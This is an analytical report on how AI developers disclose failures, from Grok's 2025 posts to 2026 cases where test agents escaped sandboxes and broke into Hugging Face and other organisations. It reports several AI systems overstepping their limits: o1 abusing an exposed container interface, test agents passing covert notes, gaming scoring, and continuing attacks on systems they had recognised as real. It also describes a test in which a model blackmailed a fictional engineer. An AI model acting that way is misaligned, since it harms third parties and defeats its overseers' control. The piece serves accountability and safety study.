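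Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". That evening, Grok's account announced that xAI had taken action "since being made aware of the content" and thanked X's users for their help, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). Three days later, xAI wrote that its staff had "observed undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July and started investigating at once. Both statements may be true, but the later one gives users less of a role.

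The explanation changed too. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That shifted some of the blame to users, although Grok had produced some of the Nazi references without prompting. PolitiFact asked xAI what it was doing about hate speech and got no reply.

In its statement of 11 July, xAI apologised and blamed an update that had reintroduced "deprecated code" for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the code, which included plain-English instructions such as one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Calling these instructions "deprecated code" made the failure sound like a technical accident, although somebody had once chosen to give them to the chatbot.

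The phrase was misleading, like a cover name. But unlike TASS, which never included the real flight plan in a Kosmos announcement, xAI published the instructions in the same statement, so readers could judge for themselves.

Anthropic took the longest to explain its problem, partly because its own checks had not detected it. By late August, developers were posting examples of Claude's poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some suspected that Anthropic was secretly limiting the model to save computing power.

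Anthropic admitted to more over time. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic status* that the company first reported faults that had affected two of its models for 56.5 hours, and later reported one that had affected another model, Sonnet 4, for almost a month. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote in *Model output quality* (2025) that the Sonnet 4 fault had affected "a small percentage" of requests. Eight days later, it published a technical report which, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), showed that the fault had affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.

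In the technical report, Anthropic traced the trouble to three separate faults. Its system had sent some requests to the wrong servers, a configuration error had corrupted some answers, and a compiler bug had interfered with Claude's word selection. The company also stated that it never reduced quality because of demand or server load.

That denial may explain why the company published so much. Users already suspected something worse than the truth and would have taken silence as confirmation, as in the "unraveling" argument. An OpenAI engineer praised the report, while a commenter on the forum Hacker News criticised the apparent lack of basic software tests. Anthropic wrote that it did not "typically share this level of technical detail", in a passage Willison quotes in *Anthropic*.

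Anthropic made a similar disclosure in 2026, when it explained three faults in its programming tool Claude Code. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company's tests and its employees' use of the tool had missed all three.

In the three cases from 2025, the company's early statements made the failure sound milder or simpler than it was. OpenAI and xAI gave better accounts three days after their first statements, and Anthropic did so more than a week after its first. The prediction about misleading words therefore fits the early statements reasonably well but the later ones badly. These later accounts are an important difference from the Soviet case, because TASS usually said nothing more about a failed mission after announcing it under a Kosmos number. But these failures were also fairly easy to admit, because the companies could fix them quickly and users had already seen the worst effects.

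### The intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and stole details about the design of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where the company built and stored its models. The New York Times revealed the intrusion on 4 July 2024, and The Star reprinted the story as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

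OpenAI executives told employees at a company meeting in April 2023 that the company's internal forum had been hacked. They also told the board, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The newspaper story appeared about fifteen months after the meeting, and until then there was no public wording to examine.

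Two people familiar with the incident told the newspaper the executives' reasons. The hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. The executives also thought the hacker was a private person and knew of no link to any foreign state, so they did not see the theft as a national security problem.

Some employees were more worried. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote to the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, saying he had leaked other information. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and the company denied that his concerns about security had led to it.

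The executives may have been sincere, but they were judging their own company's failure, and nobody outside it could check whether they were right about the hacker. The FBI would have been better placed to find out. On this evidence, OpenAI behaved as Dye's model predicts when outsiders do not know there is anything to disclose.

This case is limited evidence for the comparison with Soviet cover names. No AI system caused the intrusion, so it was an ordinary security breach rather than an AI incident. Companies in many industries also keep quiet about breaches that do not expose personal data, because the law usually does not require disclosure, so the Soviet comparison is not needed to explain OpenAI's silence.

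Still, the contrast with GPT-4o is useful because it involves the same company. OpenAI published its testers' private doubts about a failure that millions of people could see, but told the public nothing about one that was hidden from them. The hidden failure stayed secret for more than a year after executives had told the entire staff, which suggests that a company can keep a secret without Soviet censorship.

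### Bad test results in system cards

System cards are the best evidence that developers disclose some things outsiders cannot see. They are one way to keep the 2023 promise to report on new models, and companies have used them to publish some strange and unflattering results.

In September 2024 OpenAI described an incident in the system card for its o1 models. Testers had asked a model to break into a program running in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer. When the container failed to start, the model scanned the network and found a control interface for the containers that the testers had accidentally left open. It used the interface to start a new copy of the container that printed the answer, so it did not have to break into the program.

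Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, described a test with a fictional scenario in which the model read emails showing that a company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic also disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had advised against releasing an early version of the model because of how often it schemed and deceived.

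Nobody had asked about these results, and users could not have found them by chatting with the released models. They are the closest AI equivalent of a Soviet announcement that a rocket had blown up over Siberia, though the comparison is inexact because the blackmailed engineer was fictional. The o1 episode is closer to a real near miss, since the model got through an opening in an actual computer system but did no damage. The prediction about undetectable failures concerns serious incidents, and a company could publish test results like these while hiding an incident that harmed its own staff or systems.

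Readers also cannot tell what a system card leaves out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals whether a company has "softened or withheld" negative findings. Even when outside groups do the testing, developers can influence what those groups test, when they test it and what they publish. But hiding a result is riskier when an outside group's staff also know about it, which may be one reason Apollo's advice appeared in the system card.

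### Anthropic's espionage report

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations around the world, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic had discovered the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing and divided it into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work.

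In this case, Anthropic noticed the failure first and announced that its own product had helped cause real harm. The victims might have discovered the break-ins, but they would have had trouble learning which AI model the hackers had used. Anthropic volunteered that information, unlike the officials who named Kosmos 21.

Anthropic's disclosure of this campaign is the strongest case against the Soviet comparison before July 2026, but it doesn't quite refute the prediction about undetectable failures. The harm took place on other organisations' computers, and Anthropic had warned the victims and contacted the authorities before it published anything. By November many people knew about the campaign, and any of them could have told a reporter. The public learned about it roughly two months after Anthropic did, although some of that delay was reasonable while the company investigated.

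The report also followed an established practice. The *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, grades developers on safety and lists the reports they have published. Since February 2024, OpenAI had been describing how it disrupted malicious users. Google had published a similar report in January 2025, and Anthropic had already published two that year. All of these reports were about outsiders misusing a model. A company that publishes such a report admits that its safeguards let somebody through, but it can also take credit for catching them.

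### What a company gains by publishing bad news

A company that reports blackmail by its model in a fictional office shows customers and regulators that it tests its models thoroughly. If a rival publishes no such result, readers may wonder whether its models are safer or its testers less careful. Publishing also lets the company explain a frightening result before a former employee or an outside tester does.

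Disclosing an incident can also advertise a product. Anthropic's report described an AI system carrying out most of a spying campaign, which made the system look capable, and some security researchers suspected that the report was partly marketing. They also complained that it lacked the technical details other organisations would need to recognise the same attackers.

The companies did not necessarily publish for cynical reasons. Other developers can use such reports to improve their defences, and people who work on AI safety generally want companies to publish them. The same facts may serve as both a useful warning and a good advertisement, so the motives are hard to separate.

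A company gains much less by admitting that its own staff ignored an alarm or that an agent damaged the company's internal systems. Such a report would make the company look careless without making its model look impressive or its testers look thorough, so it would be better evidence of openness. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o came close to this kind of admission, but users had forced the company to address the problem.

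### Policies on reporting incidents

A company could also commit in advance by publishing rules for when and to whom it will report incidents. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for such rules at eight developers.

| Company | Published policy on reporting serious incidents | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found | A− |
| OpenAI | None found | B |
| Google DeepMind | None found | C |
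| xAI | None found | C |
| Meta | None found | D− |
| Z.ai | Chinese rules require some reports to the authorities | C− |
| DeepSeek | Chinese rules require some reports to the authorities | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Chinese rules require some reports to the authorities | D+ |

The grades cover ten indicators, so Anthropic could earn an A− without a published policy on incidents. The Chinese rules mainly concern illegal content and its removal, and were not written for an agent that escapes its test environment. Reports under these rules go to the government.

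Some American developers had made narrower promises. Anthropic committed to notifying the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its standard ones. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed a serious risk that the company had not dealt with. Both promises concerned a model's capabilities, so they would not necessarily apply to something it had already done.

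A company marked "None found" may still have an internal policy. When the institute asked OpenAI about its incident response, the company described formal plans, on-call staff and the ability to withdraw a model quickly anywhere in the world, and cited the GPT-4o rollback as a successful example. But these arrangements are for fixing failures, and a company can fix a failure without disclosing it.

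In July 2026 the institute concluded that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic still ranked first, with an overall grade of C+.

### What developers tell only one another

Under a March 2025 agreement, members of the Frontier Model Forum share information with each other about weaknesses, attackers and dangerous capabilities, including some that the public never sees. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and avoid breaking competition law.

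The members may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving their defences, designing tests or preparing for incidents. They may not use it to build a better product. This removes one good reason for staying silent, because a company can warn its rivals about a weakness without giving them a commercial advantage.

It is less clear that the arrangement covers incidents. If one member's agent escaped from its test environment, the company could tell the others which software flaw the agent had used, or that the model could now escape. Either disclosure would fit the agreement, and neither would have to mention that an escape had happened. The other members could then fix the same flaw without learning how badly the first company's safeguards had failed.

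Kolt and colleagues had proposed a wider exchange, in which governments and independent experts would receive reports of incidents and near misses from the start. The Forum began its exchange with its six member companies and said in May 2026 that it was still exploring how to share information with governments. xAI is not a member, and the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared such information with other developers.

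This private exchange fits the prediction that rivals will know more than the public, but it is only weak evidence for the Soviet comparison. Once the companies have fixed a weakness, they mostly no longer need to keep it secret from attackers. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but its May 2026 brief gives no examples and no count of what they shared. Outsiders cannot tell whether any member has used the arrangement to admit an incident of its own.

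## July 2026: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI then discovered that its own models were responsible and said so publicly the next day. Some of its employees had seen related warning signs since late May, but OpenAI did not tell the public about them until August.

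An outsider held much of the evidence, as with a stranded Soviet probe. But Soviet officials always knew when a probe was theirs, while OpenAI apparently didn't know for more than a week that its agents had attacked another company.

### Who knew what, and when

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI knew | What the public knew |
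|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this | Nothing |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to a test and let the test continue | Nothing |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service | Staff found a serious break-in to that service | Nothing |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing about Hugging Face | Nothing |
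| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | An unknown AI agent had attacked Hugging Face | The same |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | Agents had attacked OpenAI's own network | No change |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence | Its models were responsible | No change |
| 21 July | OpenAI published a statement | | OpenAI's models were responsible |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff spoke at a security conference | | The trouble went back to May |
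| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | | Staff had seen signs in May and June |

In late May the internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for one another. In June the on-call staff also noticed the board but advised that the test did not need to stop.

After the outage of 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the damaged service and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July it reported a security flaw in the software to its maker, JFrog. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

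Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agent, but suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or a freely downloadable one without safeguards. The disclosure did not mention the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own test. Western observers made a similar mistake when they guessed that Tyazhely Sputnik carried a cosmonaut.

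### Why OpenAI probably did not know

A company can conceal a failure only if it knows about it, and OpenAI's behaviour between 13 and 20 July is hard to explain if it knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Its agents were still running, and by 19 July they had gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Staff who knew that these agents were responsible for the intrusion would very probably have stopped them sooner.

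OpenAI made the connection almost by accident. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after an intrusion into its own systems, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

This account comes from OpenAI, which had a reason to prefer it, since ignorance is less damaging than a cover-up. But it has some outside support. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cited people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said on the record that the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. That doesn't quite fit OpenAI's enquiry of 17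 July, though Wolf may not have counted that, as it was a customer's question.

OpenAI's response to the Reuters story was less candid than its later report. A spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them when asked. A month later, OpenAI's report confirmed the story's main point, that the company had not noticed the intrusion until well after it was over. The spokeswoman may have been right that some details were wrong, but her statement, like Sedov's denial in 1961, cast doubt on a story without giving readers the facts.

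OpenAI's silence before 20 July is therefore not evidence for the Soviet comparison. Its admission on 21 July is weak evidence of openness, because it was a prompted disclosure, made after Hugging Face had found the intrusion. OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long, since Hugging Face had the name of the OpenAI server and law enforcement had Hugging Face's report.

### Would the earlier warnings have become public?

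OpenAI cannot so easily claim it didn't know about the warning signs, because its employees saw them at the time. Its 21 July statement came nearly eight weeks after the late-May sighting and mentioned neither that sighting nor the June alert.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board and did not understand what communication between the agents meant. That explanation is plausible in a large company running many tests at once, but the on-call staff had identified the message board only eight days before that investigation began, so people whose job was to respond to security alerts already knew about it.

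Without Hugging Face's announcement, the warnings would probably have stayed private, at least for a long time. OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in its software, but a supplier can fix a flaw without announcing that AI agents had used it. OpenAI had published a near miss before, in the system card for its o1 models. But the models it was training in May were research models that it did not plan to release, so they would not have needed system cards. Fortune (2026) later reported another episode, involving a German wiki, that OpenAI had apparently also decided not to disclose.

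There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI ordered staff to hide the May and June warnings. The people who saw them may have thought them unimportant, or told colleagues who did not pass them on. By the two-day standard that Amir and colleagues applied to hacked companies, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion promptly once it knew, but the late-May sighting looks much more like a hidden incident.

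Dye's model is weaker when applied to a large company because it assumes that the company either holds evidence or does not. At OpenAI, one team held evidence that the leaders apparently lacked. A company that keeps poor track of such warnings can truthfully say that its leaders did not know. If publishing failures harms a company, it also has less reason to look for them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI monitored its agents badly on purpose, and it has since promised to monitor them more closely. But outsiders would find it hard to tell deliberate neglect from an honest lapse.

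### "Partner to address"

OpenAI (2026) headlined its 21 July statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Someone who read only the headline could easily have thought a third party had attacked one of the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used similar language when he linked to the statement and thanked Hugging Face "for the partnership on this".

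Critics objected to the announcement at once. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who called it a masterclass in "branding and marketing". In her account, Hugging Face had caught someone using bots to exploit its security flaws, and that someone turned out to be OpenAI. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, wrote that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers rather than his marketing team would have written his press release.

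Like a cover name, the headline admitted that an incident had happened but obscured who had done what to whom.

The text below the headline was much franker. OpenAI wrote in the second sentence that its models had "driven" the incident, and explained in later paragraphs that they had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI also could not control how others reported the incident. The Record's headline, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, included what OpenAI had left out of its own.

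The word "partner" also had some basis. In a quotation for the statement, Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. He also said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. But Hugging Face had reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which had just given it access to a programme that lets security teams use OpenAI's models for defence. Delangue would soon ask for a good deal more. His approval shows that the victim accepted the wording, but not that the wording was fair to readers.

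Another line was arguably more misleading than the headline. Immediately after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, the statement said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had caught its models attacking Hugging Face, when the alert of 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own network and came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. The statement credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack on its own systems, but it gave no dates for the attack or for OpenAI's discovery, so readers could not tell how late OpenAI had been.

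The statement also called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" that involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". The description was probably accurate, but it made the models sound impressive. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood, and said nobody would admire the chemical in that case.

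The statement partly supports the prediction that developers will describe visible failures in words that hide what went wrong. OpenAI said what its models had done and which limit they had broken, but it did not explain why its monitoring had missed them, which outsiders soon wanted to know.

### What outsiders demanded

Three days after the statement, neither company had published the exact date of the attack. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) collected the complaints for Fortune. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted "far more details" and a better view of how AI companies use their models internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, asked for a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, posted a 13-point list in which he asked, among other things, whether the models had colluded. OpenAI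 promised a technical report but gave no date for it.

On 25 July Delangue called for "radical transparency". He had asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they expressed concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity as it happened.

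OpenAI released more information in stages. In late July Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement. Forlini (2026) drew attention to the difference in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. In the bullet points, OpenAI admitted that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and into a few more during other tests, but it did not name the services. It also described the main model involved, which it had first called "pre-release", as an internal prototype that it had never meant to release.

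OpenAI first spoke publicly about the events of May on 5 August, when two employees gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the organisers had invited the company, and notes that companies typically release such details in writing. Willison (2026) then had to piece together a chronology from the video for *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

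The talk was open disclosure, though a talk is a less convenient record than a report. The employees explained that agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, which made OpenAI's oversight look worse than the July statement had. Reuters had already reported part of the story, that an agent had left notes on escaping OpenAI's controls.

### What the August report added

In its 37-page technical report, OpenAI revealed that employees had seen agents on the internet in late May and had let a test continue after the alert of 27 June. It also acknowledged that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, and that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

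Outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering the June decision, so OpenAI showed real openness by publishing it. But OpenAI did so only after a victim, reporters and members of Congress had asked what went wrong, and the disclosure therefore does not refute the prediction that developers will not announce serious failures that outsiders could not have detected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had also sent OpenAI a subpoena earlier that week and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI had already promised the report in July, so the subpoena does not explain why the report exists. But a company that expects investigators to read its internal records has a good reason to include in its report what they will find.

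Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, listed several omissions from the report. It did not include the prompt that OpenAI had given the agents, and OpenAI did not respond to a question about the prompt. The report also left out code, which Hugging Face's account had included, and the agents' messages to one another, some of which OpenAI had shown at Black Hat. The missing messages matter less because OpenAI quoted several in a blog post the same day.

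More importantly, the report does not establish why the late-May sighting did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how its staff had responded. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot judge whether the long silence about the warnings was a mistake or a choice.

OpenAI also announced new rules for escalating signs that a model is misbehaving, which are supposed to make clear who decides whether to stop a test, isolate a system or notify affected parties. These rules might have prevented the intrusion, since someone with authority would have had to consider the June alert. But the decisions OpenAI lists do not include whether to tell the public, so if its agents left a test environment again without reaching another company's systems, staff could follow the rules and publish nothing.

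### The outside review

OpenAI also invited three outside researchers to examine the evidence. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third, Greenblatt of Redwood Research, had publicly questioned the company a few days earlier. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), their report, appeared on the same day as OpenAI's.

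Soviet officials did not invite foreigners to inspect failed flights, but OpenAI invited the reviewers three times. It had planned a single two-day visit, but when the reviewers pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them more data. They spent six days there in total and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

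The review corrected the public account of why the agents had attacked. OpenAI said in its July statement that the agents were looking for test solutions. The reviewers found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce the answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that their cheating would pass. They also estimated that about 700 agents had taken part, a figure missing from the July statement.

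However, OpenAI set the limits of the review. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The review period excludes both the late-May sighting and the week in which OpenAI discovered that its models were responsible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter summary, adds that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope.

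The limits also had an innocent explanation: a visit planned for two days could not have covered three months of activity. But they restricted the reviewers to studying what the agents did, not what OpenAI's staff knew. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. The main evidence that OpenAI did not know about the intrusion is therefore still its own account, along with statements from Hugging Face and the people who spoke to Reuters.

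OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review. The reviewers stated that, apart from the cuts they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues also wrote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They acknowledged that this had influenced some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their conclusions about the agents.

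## After Hugging Face: disclosures from late July to December 2026

Within two months of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic, Meta and Google had acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic published its account six days after finding the intrusions, although the two victims it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. Google knew about its incidents for about seven weeks and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Outside researchers found traces of OpenAI's agents on dozens of websites. In November, OpenAI reported a fault in one of its models that outsiders could hardly have discovered.

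The table lists the main cases in the order they became public. Each delay starts at the event, so it includes any time before the developer knew about it.

| Case | Date of event in 2026 | Who found it | Made public | Delay | Unprompted or prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three intrusions during tests | Earliest in April | Anthropic | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Unprompted |
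| UK AI Security Institute: tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models | 25–28 July | The institute, a government body | 4 August | 7 days | Published by the tester |
| Meta: one intrusion during a test | Unknown | Unknown | About 6 August | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI: agents on a German wiki | 24 May–22 June | Outside researchers | Early September | About 10 weeks | Prompted |
| Anthropic: a fourth intrusion | January | Anthropic | 9 September | 7 to 8 months | Unprompted |
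| Google: three intrusions during tests | May | Unknown | 18 September | About 4 months | Prompted |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI | 24 September | 97 days | Unclear; the Australian government announced it |
| OpenAI: US financial regulator and census websites | Unknown | OpenAI | About 25 September | Unknown | Unknown |
| Agents on the US Education Department's website | 17 June | Outside researchers | About 25 September | About 100 days | Published by the researchers |
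| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research | Unknown | OpenAI | 4 November | Unknown | Apparently unprompted |

### Anthropic's three incidents, and a fourth

Anthropic began searching the records of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. In these "capture-the-flag" tests, a model tries to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but in some tests they did.

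According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during testing. Anthropic stopped all such tests on the first day of its search for incidents and had found all three by the next day. It notified the victims on 27 July, but had still not managed to reach one of the three when it published its report three days later.

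Anthropic could have fixed the fault, told the victims privately and published nothing, so its report is better evidence of openness than OpenAI's admission, which came after Hugging Face had found the intrusion. But Anthropic could not count on secrecy either, because by 30 July the victims it had reached knew what had happened, as did Irregular, the testing firm whose systems Claude had been using.

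OpenAI's earlier disclosure also made Anthropic's admission easier, because a company that publishes second can present its failure as the milder one. Anthropic's report ends by comparing the two companies' incidents, mostly to Anthropic's advantage. It notes that Anthropic found its incidents through a "proactive review", and that its models got online through an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw to escape.

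Even so, the report includes details that a company worried only about its image would have left out. In the most serious incident, which spanned four test runs, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped the attack for that reason. In another incident, a different model's actions affected 15 real systems, including one belonging to an uninvolved security company. Anthropic used mild language for an attack on outsiders, writing that the lengths to which Claude had gone "fall short of ideal behavior".

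Anthropic's explanation became less favourable to it over time. On 30 July, the company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the main fault lay in the test set-up. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep believing the systems are simulated. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

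The first statements about the chatbot failures of 2025 had also made the problem sound simpler than it was. This time, though, anyone who read the July report could have reached the August conclusion, because the report described Opus 4.7 continuing the attack.

The July report was also incomplete. In August, while collecting records for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a set of tests that its first search had missed. In one, from January 2026, a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a fourth organisation's systems. The July report had dated the earliest incidents to April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that the company had relied on an AI agent to search about 141,000 records because it wanted to disclose quickly.

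Anthropic then extended its search far beyond its cybersecurity tests, to roughly 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The company reported that it found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". That wording does not rule out milder cases that the company did not describe.

The fourth incident is weaker evidence of openness than the first three, because Anthropic was preparing to hand records to METR, which might soon have found the incident anyway. But Anthropic could still have hidden the incident, since it was choosing which records to collect.

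### Irregular and its other clients

Irregular is a start-up that runs security tests for AI developers. Anthropic named it in the July report, and the same fault turned out to have affected at least two of its other clients.

Meta disclosed an incident about a week after Anthropic did. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Meta said that one of its models had reached the internet during a test that Irregular ran and had hacked another company. Meta attributed this to a "misconfiguration". It is unclear when the intrusion happened, who discovered it, or whether anyone had asked Meta about it before the disclosure.

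Google said nothing until 18 September, when it confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a capture-the-flag test. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported the confirmation the next day. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real company, as in one of Anthropic's incidents. Irregular said it had notified all "relevant labs" in late July.

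Google had therefore known since about the time of Anthropic's report. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google stayed quiet because it did not think the intrusions required public disclosure. Google did contact the affected companies. It may also have thought the matter minor because Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real.

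Even if the victims wanted privacy, Google could have published a report without naming them, as Anthropic had done.

Google's statement, as Sabin quotes it, opened with the importance of developing AI safely and said Google had worked with its "training partner" on changes to that partner's testing. This wording places the fix on the partner's side and makes three break-ins sound more routine. It fits the prediction that developers will describe a visible failure in words that hide what went wrong, although Google did confirm the break-ins.

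These cases come close to a natural experiment. At least two of the developers, and probably all three, learned within days of one another about intrusions caused by the same testing fault. Anthropic published within a week, Meta followed about a week later, and Google disclosed only after a newspaper asked. All three worked in the same industry and had just watched the same scandal, so the race among developers cannot by itself explain the difference.

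The order of disclosure also fits poorly with Dye's model, in which the worst news stays hidden longest. Judging by what the companies have said, Anthropic's incidents were worse than Google's, because one of its models kept attacking a system it had recognised as real. Yet Anthropic published first. It may have done so because it markets itself as a careful developer and would lose more than Google if somebody exposed a cover-up. Google's incidents may also look milder partly because Google has published less about them.

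Irregular linked these companies' secrets, so one company's disclosure could expose another's. Before 30 July, an outsider had no particular reason to suspect that a Google model had broken into anything. Once Anthropic named Irregular and described the fault, a reporter could ask which other developers had used the same tests. The announcement of Venera 4 had similarly made Kosmos 167 look suspicious.

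Google's incidents still took about seven weeks to become public. Suspicion was evidently not enough, and somebody had to get the facts. Irregular had them, but it had little reason to expose its clients because it depended on AI developers for business and had its own reputation to protect. Its spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the Google incidents involved the same security issues, but only after the story was out.

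It is also unclear whose mistake this was. Irregular told the Wall Street Journal that internet access had been available unintentionally. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and so had different expectations. Anthropic's July report used both "misunderstanding" and "misconfiguration". Meta used "misconfiguration", which suggests a wrong setting that somebody could easily correct, whereas a misunderstanding between a company and its contractor raises questions about who was supposed to be checking.

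### The Australian Medicare portal

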